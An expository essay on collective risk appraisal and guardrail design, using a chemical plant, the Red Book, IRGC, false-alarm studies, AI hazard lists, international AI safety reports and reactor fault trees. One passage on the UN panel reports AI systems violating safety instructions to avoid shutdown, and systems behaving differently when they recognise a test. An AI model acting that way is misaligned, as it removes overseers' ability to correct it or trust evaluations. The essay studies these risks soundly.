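# Collective risk appraisal and the design of guardrails for transformative technology

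## The basic terms and the steps from a feared harm to a design requirement

In collective risk appraisal, several groups work under agreed rules to find out what could go wrong with a technology, how likely that is and how bad it would be, and outsiders can challenge the result. The alternative is for the developer to do this alone. Governments, engineers and scientists have appraised nuclear reactors, sea dikes and gene splicing, with varying success, and are now trying to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The aim is to produce written requirements for what a machine, a firm or a public body must do.

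A company wants to build a chemical plant at the edge of a town. It would keep a tank of chlorine half a kilometre from a school, and its waste water would carry traces of a new compound into the river. The chlorine is a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, however unlikely, so it remains a hazard even in a strong tank. A risk is a possible harm described by how likely and how severe it is, such as a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year that a hose bursts and the gas injures children at the school. (This and the other figures for the town are illustrative.) Toxicologists disagree about whether small doses of the new compound cause cancer, and some suspect effects that nobody has yet looked for. This is deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

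Before the council decides anything about the plant, it carries out a risk appraisal, in which it collects the experts' estimates and finds out what worries the residents, some of whom doubt that the company would tell them about a leak. The council then makes a judgement of tolerability, deciding whether the town may run this risk for the sake of a benefit (here, jobs), provided that someone keeps it under control. If the council says yes to the chlorine, "under control" needs a specific meaning, such as a rule that the site never holds more than twenty tonnes. A design criterion is a requirement like this one, specific enough that one can check whether a system or institution meets it. A guardrail is a limit meant to keep the risk within what the council has judged tolerable. It can be technical (a valve that stops the filling at twenty tonnes), legal (a permit that lapses if the company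 stores more) or institutional (an inspector with the power to close the site).

### The steps in order

| Step | What people do in the town | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Engineers and residents write down whatever could cause harm: the tank, the delivery lorries, the waste water | A list of hazards, with the people and places each could reach |
| Estimate them | Analysts work out how likely and how severe each harm is | Estimates, with their assumptions and uncertainties |
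| Gather concerns | Officials ask the people affected what they fear and value, by survey, hearing or citizens' panel | A record of concerns, including any hazard missing from the list |
| Judge what is tolerable | The council weighs estimates, concerns and benefits | A verdict on each risk: leave it alone, run it under control, or refuse it |
| Write the criterion | Engineers and lawyers turn the verdict into a requirement | A limit, and a way to test for it |
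| Check it | Inspectors test the plant | Results, including near misses |
| Revise it | The council reopens whatever the results put in doubt | A corrected list, estimate or limit, with which the work starts again |

The steps are in logical order, but real appraisals return to earlier ones. Residents who know that the river floods the tanker route every spring may point out a hazard that the engineers missed, and the list then has to be revised. Analysts also need some idea of the possible controls before they can finish an estimate, because the danger to the school depends on whether the tank holds twenty tonnes or two hundred. Mistakes in the first row tend to do the most harm. Critics can challenge a poor estimate, but if nobody lists a hazard, nobody estimates it, sets a limit for it or inspects for it.

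### Two accounts of the process

The classic text on estimating risk is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book. Congress asked for it after years of bitter dispute over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, partly to learn whether to take the scientific analysis away from the agencies that wrote the rules. The committee divided regulation into risk assessment and risk management. In risk assessment, analysts use the available facts to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard. In risk management, officials choose among policy options, considering engineering, cost and politics as well as the assessment.

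Assessment in this scheme has four steps, illustrated here with the compound in the town's river. In hazard identification, toxicologists ask whether the compound can cause cancer, usually through animal tests, because few chemicals have conclusive human data. In dose-response assessment, they relate the dose to the chance of a tumour. In exposure assessment, analysts estimate how much of the compound the townspeople would take in and for how long, with or without a filter on the outflow. In risk characterisation, they combine dose-response and exposure to estimate how many people would fall ill, and say how uncertain the estimate is. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in a history of its own work, credits the Red Book with principles the agency has used ever since.

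Those four steps do not include residents' fears. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies report, defines the committee's terms. It notes that some people used "risk assessment" more broadly to include the study of perceived risks, but it assigns that study to risk management, along with economic and social analysis.

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent body founded in Switzerland in 2003, divides the process differently from the Red Book. A team led by Ortwin Renn wrote its framework, published in 2005 as the *White Paper on Risk Governance*, and IRGC (2017) issued a revised summary. The process starts with a pre-assessment, in which the parties work out what the problem is and whom it affects. Appraisal, evaluation and management follow in that order, with communication and the involvement of affected groups throughout. Appraisal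 has two parts. Risk assessment covers what can be measured, much as in the Red Book. Concern assessment systematically studies what different groups associate with the hazard: the benefits and harms they expect, the values at stake for them, and whether they think others will get the benefits while they bear the danger. IRGC treats this as research, and wants psychologists, sociologists and other social scientists to do it using their best methods.

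The Red Book and the IRGC scheme differ in when the town council would hear the residents. Under the Red Book, the council could hear them as part of its decision, after the scientific estimate has been made. Under the IRGC scheme, it hears them during the appraisal, when their answers can still change what the analysts estimate.

IRGC's example is the North Sea herring fishery. Regulators ignored signs of low stocks, the fishery collapsed in 1975, and they closed it until 1981. When the signs returned in 1995, they imposed quotas quickly. They now had better stock assessments and a concern assessment, which covered what fishermen and the industry feared from another collapse. IRGC credits the combination of the two for the stock's recovery by 2003 without a closure. It is unclear from this case how much the concern assessment added, because the regulators also had better science and were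 motivated by the memory of the first collapse. The two kinds of assessment also don't automatically get equal weight. *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019), a commentary on the framework from Regulatory Frontlines, warns that technical data may crowd out social and political data in the earliest phase, when people are still deciding what counts as a risk.

IRGC sorts risks into three classes after appraisal. A risk is acceptable if there is no need to reduce it, tolerable if the benefit justifies taking it with suitable precautions, and intolerable if no precaution would be enough. Some regulators set numerical boundaries between these classes, but the judgement depends on more than numbers. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, for example, several countries halted or phased out nuclear power while others went on building reactors. When too little is known for a reliable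 estimate, as with the town's new compound, IRGC advises avoiding irreversible decisions and making whatever is exposed to the risk better able to withstand surprises.

The Red Book and IRGC accounts differ mainly over which kinds of knowledge belong in the appraisal. They are often contrasted by saying that the Red Book separates science from policy and IRGC joins them, but this is only half right. IRGC supports a clear separation of responsibility for appraisal from responsibility for management, to promote objectivity and accountability. The Red Book committee declined to recommend that agencies put their assessors in a separate organisation.

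### Keeping values out of the estimate

William Ruckelshaus, who headed EPA in 1983, wanted a stricter separation, with risk assessment resting on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only". *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991), published in Regulation, repeats his remark with approval. He feared that the public would lose confidence if it suspected that policy had influenced the estimates. The main objection is that some influence is unavoidable.

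The first choice is which harms to count. IRGC defines risk by its consequences for something that humans value, so nobody can state a risk without first deciding what is valuable. If the analysts of the river compound count cancers and leave out dead fish, they make a choice that toxicology cannot justify. Estimating the cancer risk requires more choices. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and some do not, and an assessor who counts them all will often make the compound look more dangerous. The Red Book committee found 25 such decision points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. *Introduction to Symposium*, the preface to a collection of papers on risk assessment and the law, puts the total for a full assessment at nearly fifty.

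Default assumptions can move the answer a long way. Experimenters give animals high doses, because low ones would produce too few tumours to notice, and analysts then have to extend the curve down to the doses that people meet. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 per cent. Agencies often worry about risks as small as one in 100,000. Several mathematical curves fit the high-dose data reasonably well and then diverge below it. The committee cited calculations for a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen, in which analysts used three models to find the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million:

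- 0.03 parts per billion on the one-hit model, in which a single event in a cell can start a tumour;
- 0.04 parts per billion on the multistage model, in which a cell passes through several stages;
- 2.7 parts per billion on the multihit model, in which it takes several hits.

The highest figure is ninety times the lowest. (The chapter's remark on which model implies the lower risk seems to have the comparison backwards. If it takes a larger dose to do the same harm, each unit of dose is less dangerous, so the multihit model gives the lower risk.)

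An official who picks the one-hit model because it is the cautious option is making a policy decision, and the National Academies committee accepted that policy "inevitably" affects some of these choices. Being cautious in every choice doesn't solve the problem, because the effects multiply. If ten choices each doubled the estimate, the final figure would be about a thousand times higher, and a council that saw only that figure could not tell how much of it came from evidence.

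The committee responded by keeping the distinction between science and policy as a rule of disclosure. In *Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the National Academies report, it asked agencies to write a full assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance, make it public, and mark which conclusions rest on science and which on policy. Independent scientists would review the assessment, but the agency would not have to follow their advice. The committee also wanted uniform guidelines that set the default choices in advance, making it harder for an agency to use an alarming model for a substance it wanted to ban and a reassuring one for a substance it preferred to leave alone.

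The National Research Council committee rejected a separate organisation for risk assessment partly because its survey of four agencies gave no clear evidence that administrative separation kept policy out of the estimates, and partly because assessors need to tell decision-makers how uncertain an estimate is. The survey is weak evidence, because the committee itself admitted that the agencies differed too much for easy comparison and that predicting the effect of a reorganisation was a matter of judgement.

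Disclosure works well for choices between named options, because anyone who reads that the analysts used the one-hit model can ask for the multihit figure. It works less well for choices that assessors make without noticing. The committee conceded that a scientist's weighing of animal studies mixes fact, experience and personal values that are hard to separate, and it claimed only that assessors could identify most of the places where policy intruded. A harm that nobody thought to count will not appear in the document. That is probably the best argument for a concern assessment, since people who fish in the river are likely to ask about harm to the fish even if the assessors overlooked it.

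### A requirement that someone can check

Suppose the council allows the plant and writes into the permit that "the system shall be safe". Everyone can sign this, because it commits no one to anything. The company can call the plant safe as long as nobody has died, a resident can call any plant with a chlorine tank unsafe, and the inspector has nothing to measure. Now suppose the permit instead limits the compound to 0.03 parts per billion in the outflow. An independent laboratory samples the outflow every week on a day it chooses, and the river authority shuts the outflow on the day a sample fails.

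This version is usable because it specifies a quantity that an instrument can measure, a limit on it, a test, and who must act on the result. If the company chose the day of the test, it could sample when production was low. And if no one had the power to shut the outflow, the town could only record violations.

Criteria for institutions can take the same form. Because some residents expect the company to hide a leak, the council could require it to alert the fire service within ten minutes of any release. The fire service would test this with unannounced drills, and the council would suspend the permit if the company failed one.

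Only a model can turn the council's verdict into a limit, because the council tolerated a risk and the laboratory measures a concentration. AI developers need a similar link when they test a system for an ability in order to limit a harm. Suppose the compound were the nitrosamine, the council would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, and people responded just as the rats did. The permit could then set the limit at 0.03 or at 2.7 parts per billion, depending on the model. The laboratory's samples can show whether the plant meets the limit, but not whether the limit keeps the risk to the level the council accepted.

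So the permit should record the model and data behind its limit, and a date for reviewing them. In a fuller version of this approach, which IRGC calls planned adaptive regulation, regulators schedule the review when they write the rule, monitor how the rule performs, and pay for research on the uncertainties behind it. IRGC cites air-quality standards in the United States and Europe and flood management in the Netherlands as examples, but in 2017 it still considered the full combination rare. Under this approach, the town would pay for a study of the compound at low doses, with results due before the permit comes up for renewal, and the council would commit to considering either a higher or a lower limit.

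## Finding the hazards and telling real ones from imagined ones

The engineers in the town left the flooded tanker route off their list because none of them had driven it in spring. Analysts have several methods to reduce such omissions. They also have to avoid listing too much, because a list of every fear is of little use to a council with one inspector.

### Ways of building the list

One method is to start from a feared outcome and work back. The analyst starts with chlorine reaching the school and asks what would have to happen first. Perhaps a hose bursts and the shut-off valve also sticks, or a lorry overturns at the gate. The resulting diagram is a fault tree, which breaks a failure into the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, credit the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with the first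 large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Fault trees are good at exposing unlikely combinations, but each covers only the outcome the analyst chose, so a tree for chlorine reaching the school would not uncover the danger to fish in the river.

Working forward can turn up outcomes that nobody feared. In an event tree, the analyst starts with a failure, such as the burst hose, and follows each branch according to whether the valve and alarm work and the operator acts correctly. Chemical engineers also go through a plant pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or reversed. The branches multiply, so the team has to stop somewhere, and it is tempting to leave out what happens beyond the factory fence.

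Analysts who use fault trees and event trees assume that they know the parts of a system and how those parts can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption holds much better for reactors and aircraft than for frontier AI systems, which do many kinds of tasks in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

People can record incidents and near misses without a theory of how the plant works. A driver who reports that a hose came loose but didn't leak may be telling the council about a failure missing from every diagram. But records come late when a disease takes decades to develop, and they contain nothing about accidents that haven't happened yet. People also leave out what embarrasses them. And a record does no good if nobody acts on it: the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning about asbestos to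 1898.

A team can also scan for early signs. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose which signs to watch for on the road to some large change caused by AI. Experts first name milestones that might lead to the change, then draw arrows between them to show where progress on one depends on another. The milestones that support many others become the "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Much depends on asking people about things they know, so Cremer and Whittlestone would ask machine-learning researchers what their everyday methods can't do and turn the answers into milestones, rather than ask them for the milestones to human-level AI. The method, which they call a prototype, assumes that abilities arrive in a sequence that experts can partly foresee, so it would give no warning of a change that came by a route nobody had drawn.

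The easiest method is to pool published lists of hazards. This keeps the council from overlooking well-known hazards, but it cannot reveal one that no one has written down. It also makes repetition look like confirmation. If ten lists include a hazard because they all copied it from the same paper, the council has only one piece of evidence.

### Grounds for taking a hazard seriously

Before any harm has occurred, people can judge a suspected risk only by the reasons for suspecting it. The reasons usually offered are a plausible mechanism, a demonstration in controlled conditions, a close historical parallel, and observed precursors. Calling a risk real at this stage means that there is good reason to think the hazard could lead to the harm. How likely the harm is remains a separate question.

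Two American alarms of the 1970s are useful tests because each had reasonable grounds and turned out to be wrong. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons", describes both.

In 1977, the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after controlled experiments showed that it caused bladder cancer in rats. The finding about rats has held up. The mistake was applying it to people, because saccharin appears to cause the cancer through a process that does not matter in humans, though a few scientists still disagree. Regulators could not have known about this difference at the time. An experiment provides evidence about what happens under its own conditions, and applying the result elsewhere requires a further argument.

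In 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. One theory held that epidemics came every eleven years, and another that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy. Both suggested an epidemic in the coming winter. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

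Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on the science of the day, and they may be right. But the reasons for it were less independent than they looked, since both cycles and the rule about new strains came from the same short history of epidemics. British researchers also gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study found that it would cause only mild disease in monkeys. Six volunteers are very few, but an experiment on the virus itself should count for more than a theory about when epidemics recur. One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although it would have kept mass vaccination possible without yet exposing anyone to the side effects.

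A plausible mechanism alone is the weakest of the four grounds, because an ingenious person can describe how almost anything might cause harm. Radio waves from mobile phones, for instance, produce measurable responses in cells, but Hansen and Tickner report that nobody knows whether the responses are harmful. Mechanisms are more useful for ruling out hazards, when the proposed mechanism contradicts something well tested. The best ground is probably a precursor that is a smaller version of the same harm in the same setting. A laboratory demonstration comes next if there is a reason to expect the result to hold outside the laboratory. Historical parallels are easy to overrate. One decent ground is enough to keep a hazard on the list of those to estimate. An expensive or irreversible response should require at least two grounds that don't rest on the same assumption.

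### Particle colliders and the Year 2000 fault

Before large particle colliders started up on Long Island in 2000 and near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself, or a microscopic black hole that would grow. These fears rested only on proposed mechanisms that required several unproven assumptions to hold at once. Physicists still examined them because, if the fears were right, the planet would be destroyed.

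Physicists could assess the danger of a collider making strangelets without settling whether strangelets exist. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions made matter that consumed whatever it touched, astronomers should see the results.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not fully establish that collider experiments are safe. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates moves at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave their product nearly still, with time to do damage. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving product and have survived. Their survival is also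 better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, while our existence does not depend on a distant neutron star.

The cosmic-ray comparison is persuasive because collisions similar to the feared ones have already happened in nature, many more times than they will in any laboratory. Its strength depends on how closely the natural collisions match the artificial ones, so the point about speed was worth raising. Most new technologies have no such natural record.

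Concern about the Year 2000 fault had much better grounds. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Anyone who could read the code could see the mechanism. Engineers set clocks forward and watched programs fail. Some payment terminals had already rejected bank cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January.

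People have argued ever since about whether this was a success or a false alarm. The quiet new year can't settle the argument, because it would have followed either from repairs that worked or from a fault that was never serious. Sceptics point to countries that did little and had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers or bought software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. A fair test would compare similar systems, some repaired and some not.

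The evidence from before the date is more useful than the outcome. It shows that the fault was real and that many programs would have failed without repair. It gives much less support to the forecasts of general collapse, because a test on one machine cannot show how failures would spread between organisations.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume draws twelve lessons from fourteen case studies of hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs. The agency wanted to know whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. In every case there had been a warning, and nobody had taken preventive action in time. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but no suitable example emerged. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's *Late lessons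 from early warnings* (2013) returned to the question of unnecessary precaution.

They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from four works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies, then in national reviews, and then in journal articles.

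| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States |
| The evidence is unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where they left out radioactive waste |
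| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Of the 88 cases that critics alleged were false alarms, four (less than 5 per cent) met a strict definition, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The count can't support this. It shows how often the critics were right, but measuring how often precautionary regulation is mistaken would require a sample of all such regulation, including rules that no critic wrote about.

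The definition also lowers the number of false alarms. Harmlessness is hard to prove. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed just one substance in its class for things that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 unresolved cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms. Excluding alarms that didn't lead to regulation makes sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out the MMR scare. British parents had fewer children vaccinated during that scare, and large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. For the purpose of telling real hazards from imagined ones, it is as clear a false alarm as any on the list. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

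The more useful finding is that 28 of the 88 risks were real, so a hazard should not come off the list merely because someone has called it a scare. The 2001 volume has the opposite selection problem. Its editors chose hazards that had proved harmful, so its cases show the harm that ignoring a warning can cause but not how often early warnings are right.

### Lists of AI hazards

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the largest attempt to pool published AI risks. Jackson and colleagues value it for showing how varied the risks are, but note that many entries overlap, so its length doesn't show how many separate hazards there are.

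Lists of catastrophic AI risks have drawn on academic literature, expert workshops, legislation, reported incidents and government policy. Chin surveyed these lists in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) and found that the choice and grouping of risks seemed fairly subjective. Official lists also differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A Chinese framework has separate headings for cognitive and ethical risks. Chin's own list has six risks, three of which he chose because leading developers already test for them. This is a reasonable way to pick examples, but it shows how a hazard can be listed because it was on an earlier list.

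Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to break this habit by working forward from a system's properties. They accept that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm, so they sample the possibilities in an orderly way. Their scheme has four categories:

- capabilities, or what the system can do;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or hacking;
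- affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act;
- impact domains, where the harm would land: individuals, society or the biosphere.

Each category branches into narrower items and finally into single hazards. Assessors then examine one item at a time, holding everything else fixed and supposing that the item reaches its highest plausible level for that system. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Assessors might ask, for example, how good a system's reasoning would have to become before it could manipulate people in sophisticated ways. They can also start from society and ask how much its ability to sort truth from falsehood would have to weaken before existing systems could exploit it.

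The assessors also ask what would happen if the system succeeded at something people don't want, or failed at something they do want. Both together can be worse than either alone. For example, a system that plans very well but follows safety guidelines badly may carry out a dangerous plan competently. In a last exercise, the assessors look for items that make each other worse, which they would miss if they changed only one at a time.

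Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth because they consider it more important to address the right question than to answer it well. This suits the early stage of an appraisal, but the individual hazards in their scheme are only examples, and assessors have to add others for the system they are assessing. The categories help assessors decide where to look, but finding hazards still depends on what they know. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but this is not an independent endorsement because Wisakanto co-wrote their paper.

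### Two international assessments

The nations at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the report's content. They found that AI capabilities had continued to improve, and grouped the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. According to a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

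The UN General Assembly set up a standing body in 2025, and in July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and 34 other countries have one. Bengio chairs it jointly with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, so agreement between the UN panel and the Bletchley series is not fully independent confirmation. The panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

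- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic effects;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Some of the harms it lists have already happened. Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material are becoming more common, criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, and the panel reports several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforced what users already believed. For these hazards, the remaining questions are about scale and cause. Other harms are still only possibilities, such as novices using AI to make biological weapons, or people losing control of highly autonomous systems.

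The grounds for the loss-of-control hazard are mixed. The mechanism is plausible, and in controlled laboratory demonstrations AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. As with saccharin, the laboratory result may not carry over to ordinary use, but the panel gives some reason to think it does, reporting growing evidence that AI agents (systems that act towards goals with little supervision) already violate instructions. There is no close historical parallel. These grounds are easily enough to keep the hazard on the list and fund more research, but a disobeyed instruction is a small precursor and doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. The Reuters article *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but science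 can seldom guarantee this of any technology, so the demonstrations and precursors are better reasons for concern.

The panel could not establish how dangerous the leading systems are, partly because the tests are unreliable. A system may have memorised the answers during training, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share, and no outside body verifies the risk thresholds that developers set for themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that even if developers shared everything, a test could show that a dangerous ability exists, but finding nothing might only mean that the testers had not tried hard enough.

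The panel also could not say how AI affects employment in general. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this difference as evidence that institutions matter, though two studies in two countries could differ for other reasons. It found few measurements of whether existing rules and safeguards work in practice. Policymakers may therefore have to act on incomplete evidence or wait until it is too late, which the panel calls an "evidence dilemma".

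The panel did not try to cover every risk, and the evidence available to it came mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Existing safeguards may not fit some hazards, and the panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa conducted in local languages over mobile money platforms.

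## Estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened

Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes. American engineers had no accidents to count when they first had to estimate how often a commercial reactor's core would melt, and nobody today has a count of AI catastrophes. Analysts can still estimate the chance of such an accident by breaking it into smaller failures that have happened before, or by asking people who know the subject.

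### Two pumps and a switchboard

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and either one can supply enough water to keep the fuel from melting if a cooling pipe breaks. Engineers know from long experience that each pump fails to start once in 100 demands. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The engineers put "no emergency water" at the top of their fault tree. Both pumps would have to fail, so they put the two failures under an AND gate, which means that everything beneath it must happen. Then they ask why one pump might fail. Its motor could seize, it could lose power, or a worker could have left its valve shut. Any one of these is enough, so they go under an OR gate. The engineers continue downwards until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. Then they calculate back up the tree, multiplying the probabilities at each AND gate and adding them at each OR gate. (Adding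 is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.)

For the two pumps, the AND gate gives 1/100 × 1/100, or one failure in 10,000 demands. This is correct only if the pumps fail independently, so that a failure of one tells the engineers nothing about the other. Suppose instead that both take their electricity from the same switchboard, and that a dead switchboard causes one in ten of each pump's failures. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands, but there are now two ways to lose both:

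- the switchboard fails and stops both pumps, once in 1,000 demands;
- the pumps fail for separate reasons, with a chance of about 0.009 × 0.009, or once in 12,000 demands.

Together these come to about once in 925 demands. The risk is nearly eleven times what the engineers first calculated, and the switchboard accounts for over 90 per cent of it.

Adding a third pump on the same switchboard would cut the risk by only about 7 per cent, whereas it would cut the risk a hundredfold if the pumps failed independently. Buying a second switchboard would reduce the risk much more than buying a third pump.

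The estimate also depends on data that are often missing. Both pumps would fail together about once in 5,000 demands if the switchboard caused one pump failure in 100 instead of one in ten, and about once in 500 if it caused one in five. Records of single-pump failures often do not show whether the other pump would have failed too, and joint failures are so rare that there may be none on record.

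The engineers then put numbers on an event tree, starting with the pipe break, which happens once in 1,000 years. The pumps fail one time in 925. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, fails to hold the radioactivity one time in ten. Multiplying the chances of all three gives a release about once in nine million years. But the switchboard may also power the sprays that protect the building. If the building always failed when the switchboard did, a release would be about nine times as likely, so the engineers also have to look for causes that the branches share.

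### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published an upper limit on the damage a reactor accident could do, but did not estimate how likely an accident was, and opponents of nuclear power used the figure to support their case. In the 1960s the AEC tried to add a probability. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The American Nuclear Society adds that regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and that the AEC did not publish them.

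In 1972 the agency tried again, using fault trees and event trees that the Defense Department and NASA had developed. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then replaced the AEC as regulator, published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

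Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace thousands of paths from an initial fault to a melted core, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system along the way would fail. They used data on pumps, pipes and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. To estimate the harm, they analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

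The team concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, so a country with 100 reactors would have a one-in-200 chance of a melt each year. The most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. An accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years across the 100 reactors, as often as a meteor would kill that many Americans. The team thought its probabilities might be five times too high or too low, so the rate of core melts could be between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years.

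Nobody could check this estimate against experience. American reactors of the same type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, but they would have had an even chance of avoiding one for that long if the true rate had been one melt per 300 reactor-years. Any claim that melts were much rarer than that had to come from the model.

The comparison with meteors was also misleading, because it included only deaths soon after the accident. The team said it had no comparable figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of accident. But it also estimated that a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly and then cause about 170 cancers a year, a number that would fall over the following decades.

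### The Lewis review

Fierce criticism of the study led the Commission to set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included past critics and defenders of the study, and people who had taken no part in the dispute. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but found many of the calculations deficient. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right, but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

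The team probably understated some risks and overstated others. It treated shared causes inadequately, and Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as it claimed. But it also overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates both problems. It burned the cables of several safety systems at once, but the operators kept the core cool with pumps meant for other purposes.

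Some of the difficulties came from the trees. AND and OR gates allow only two states, such as a valve being open or shut, but real valves leak, and a fire may be out in a minute or burn for hours. A reactor also has perhaps billions of possible paths. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed anything that would change the total much.

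The review group also found the report so obscure that outside experts struggled to follow its calculations. According to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the group complained that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent criticism. Policymakers mostly read the executive summary, which gave little sign of the uncertainty, and the NRC disowned that summary. In a short NRC history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces these problems to AEC officials who wanted to prove to the public that reactors were safe.

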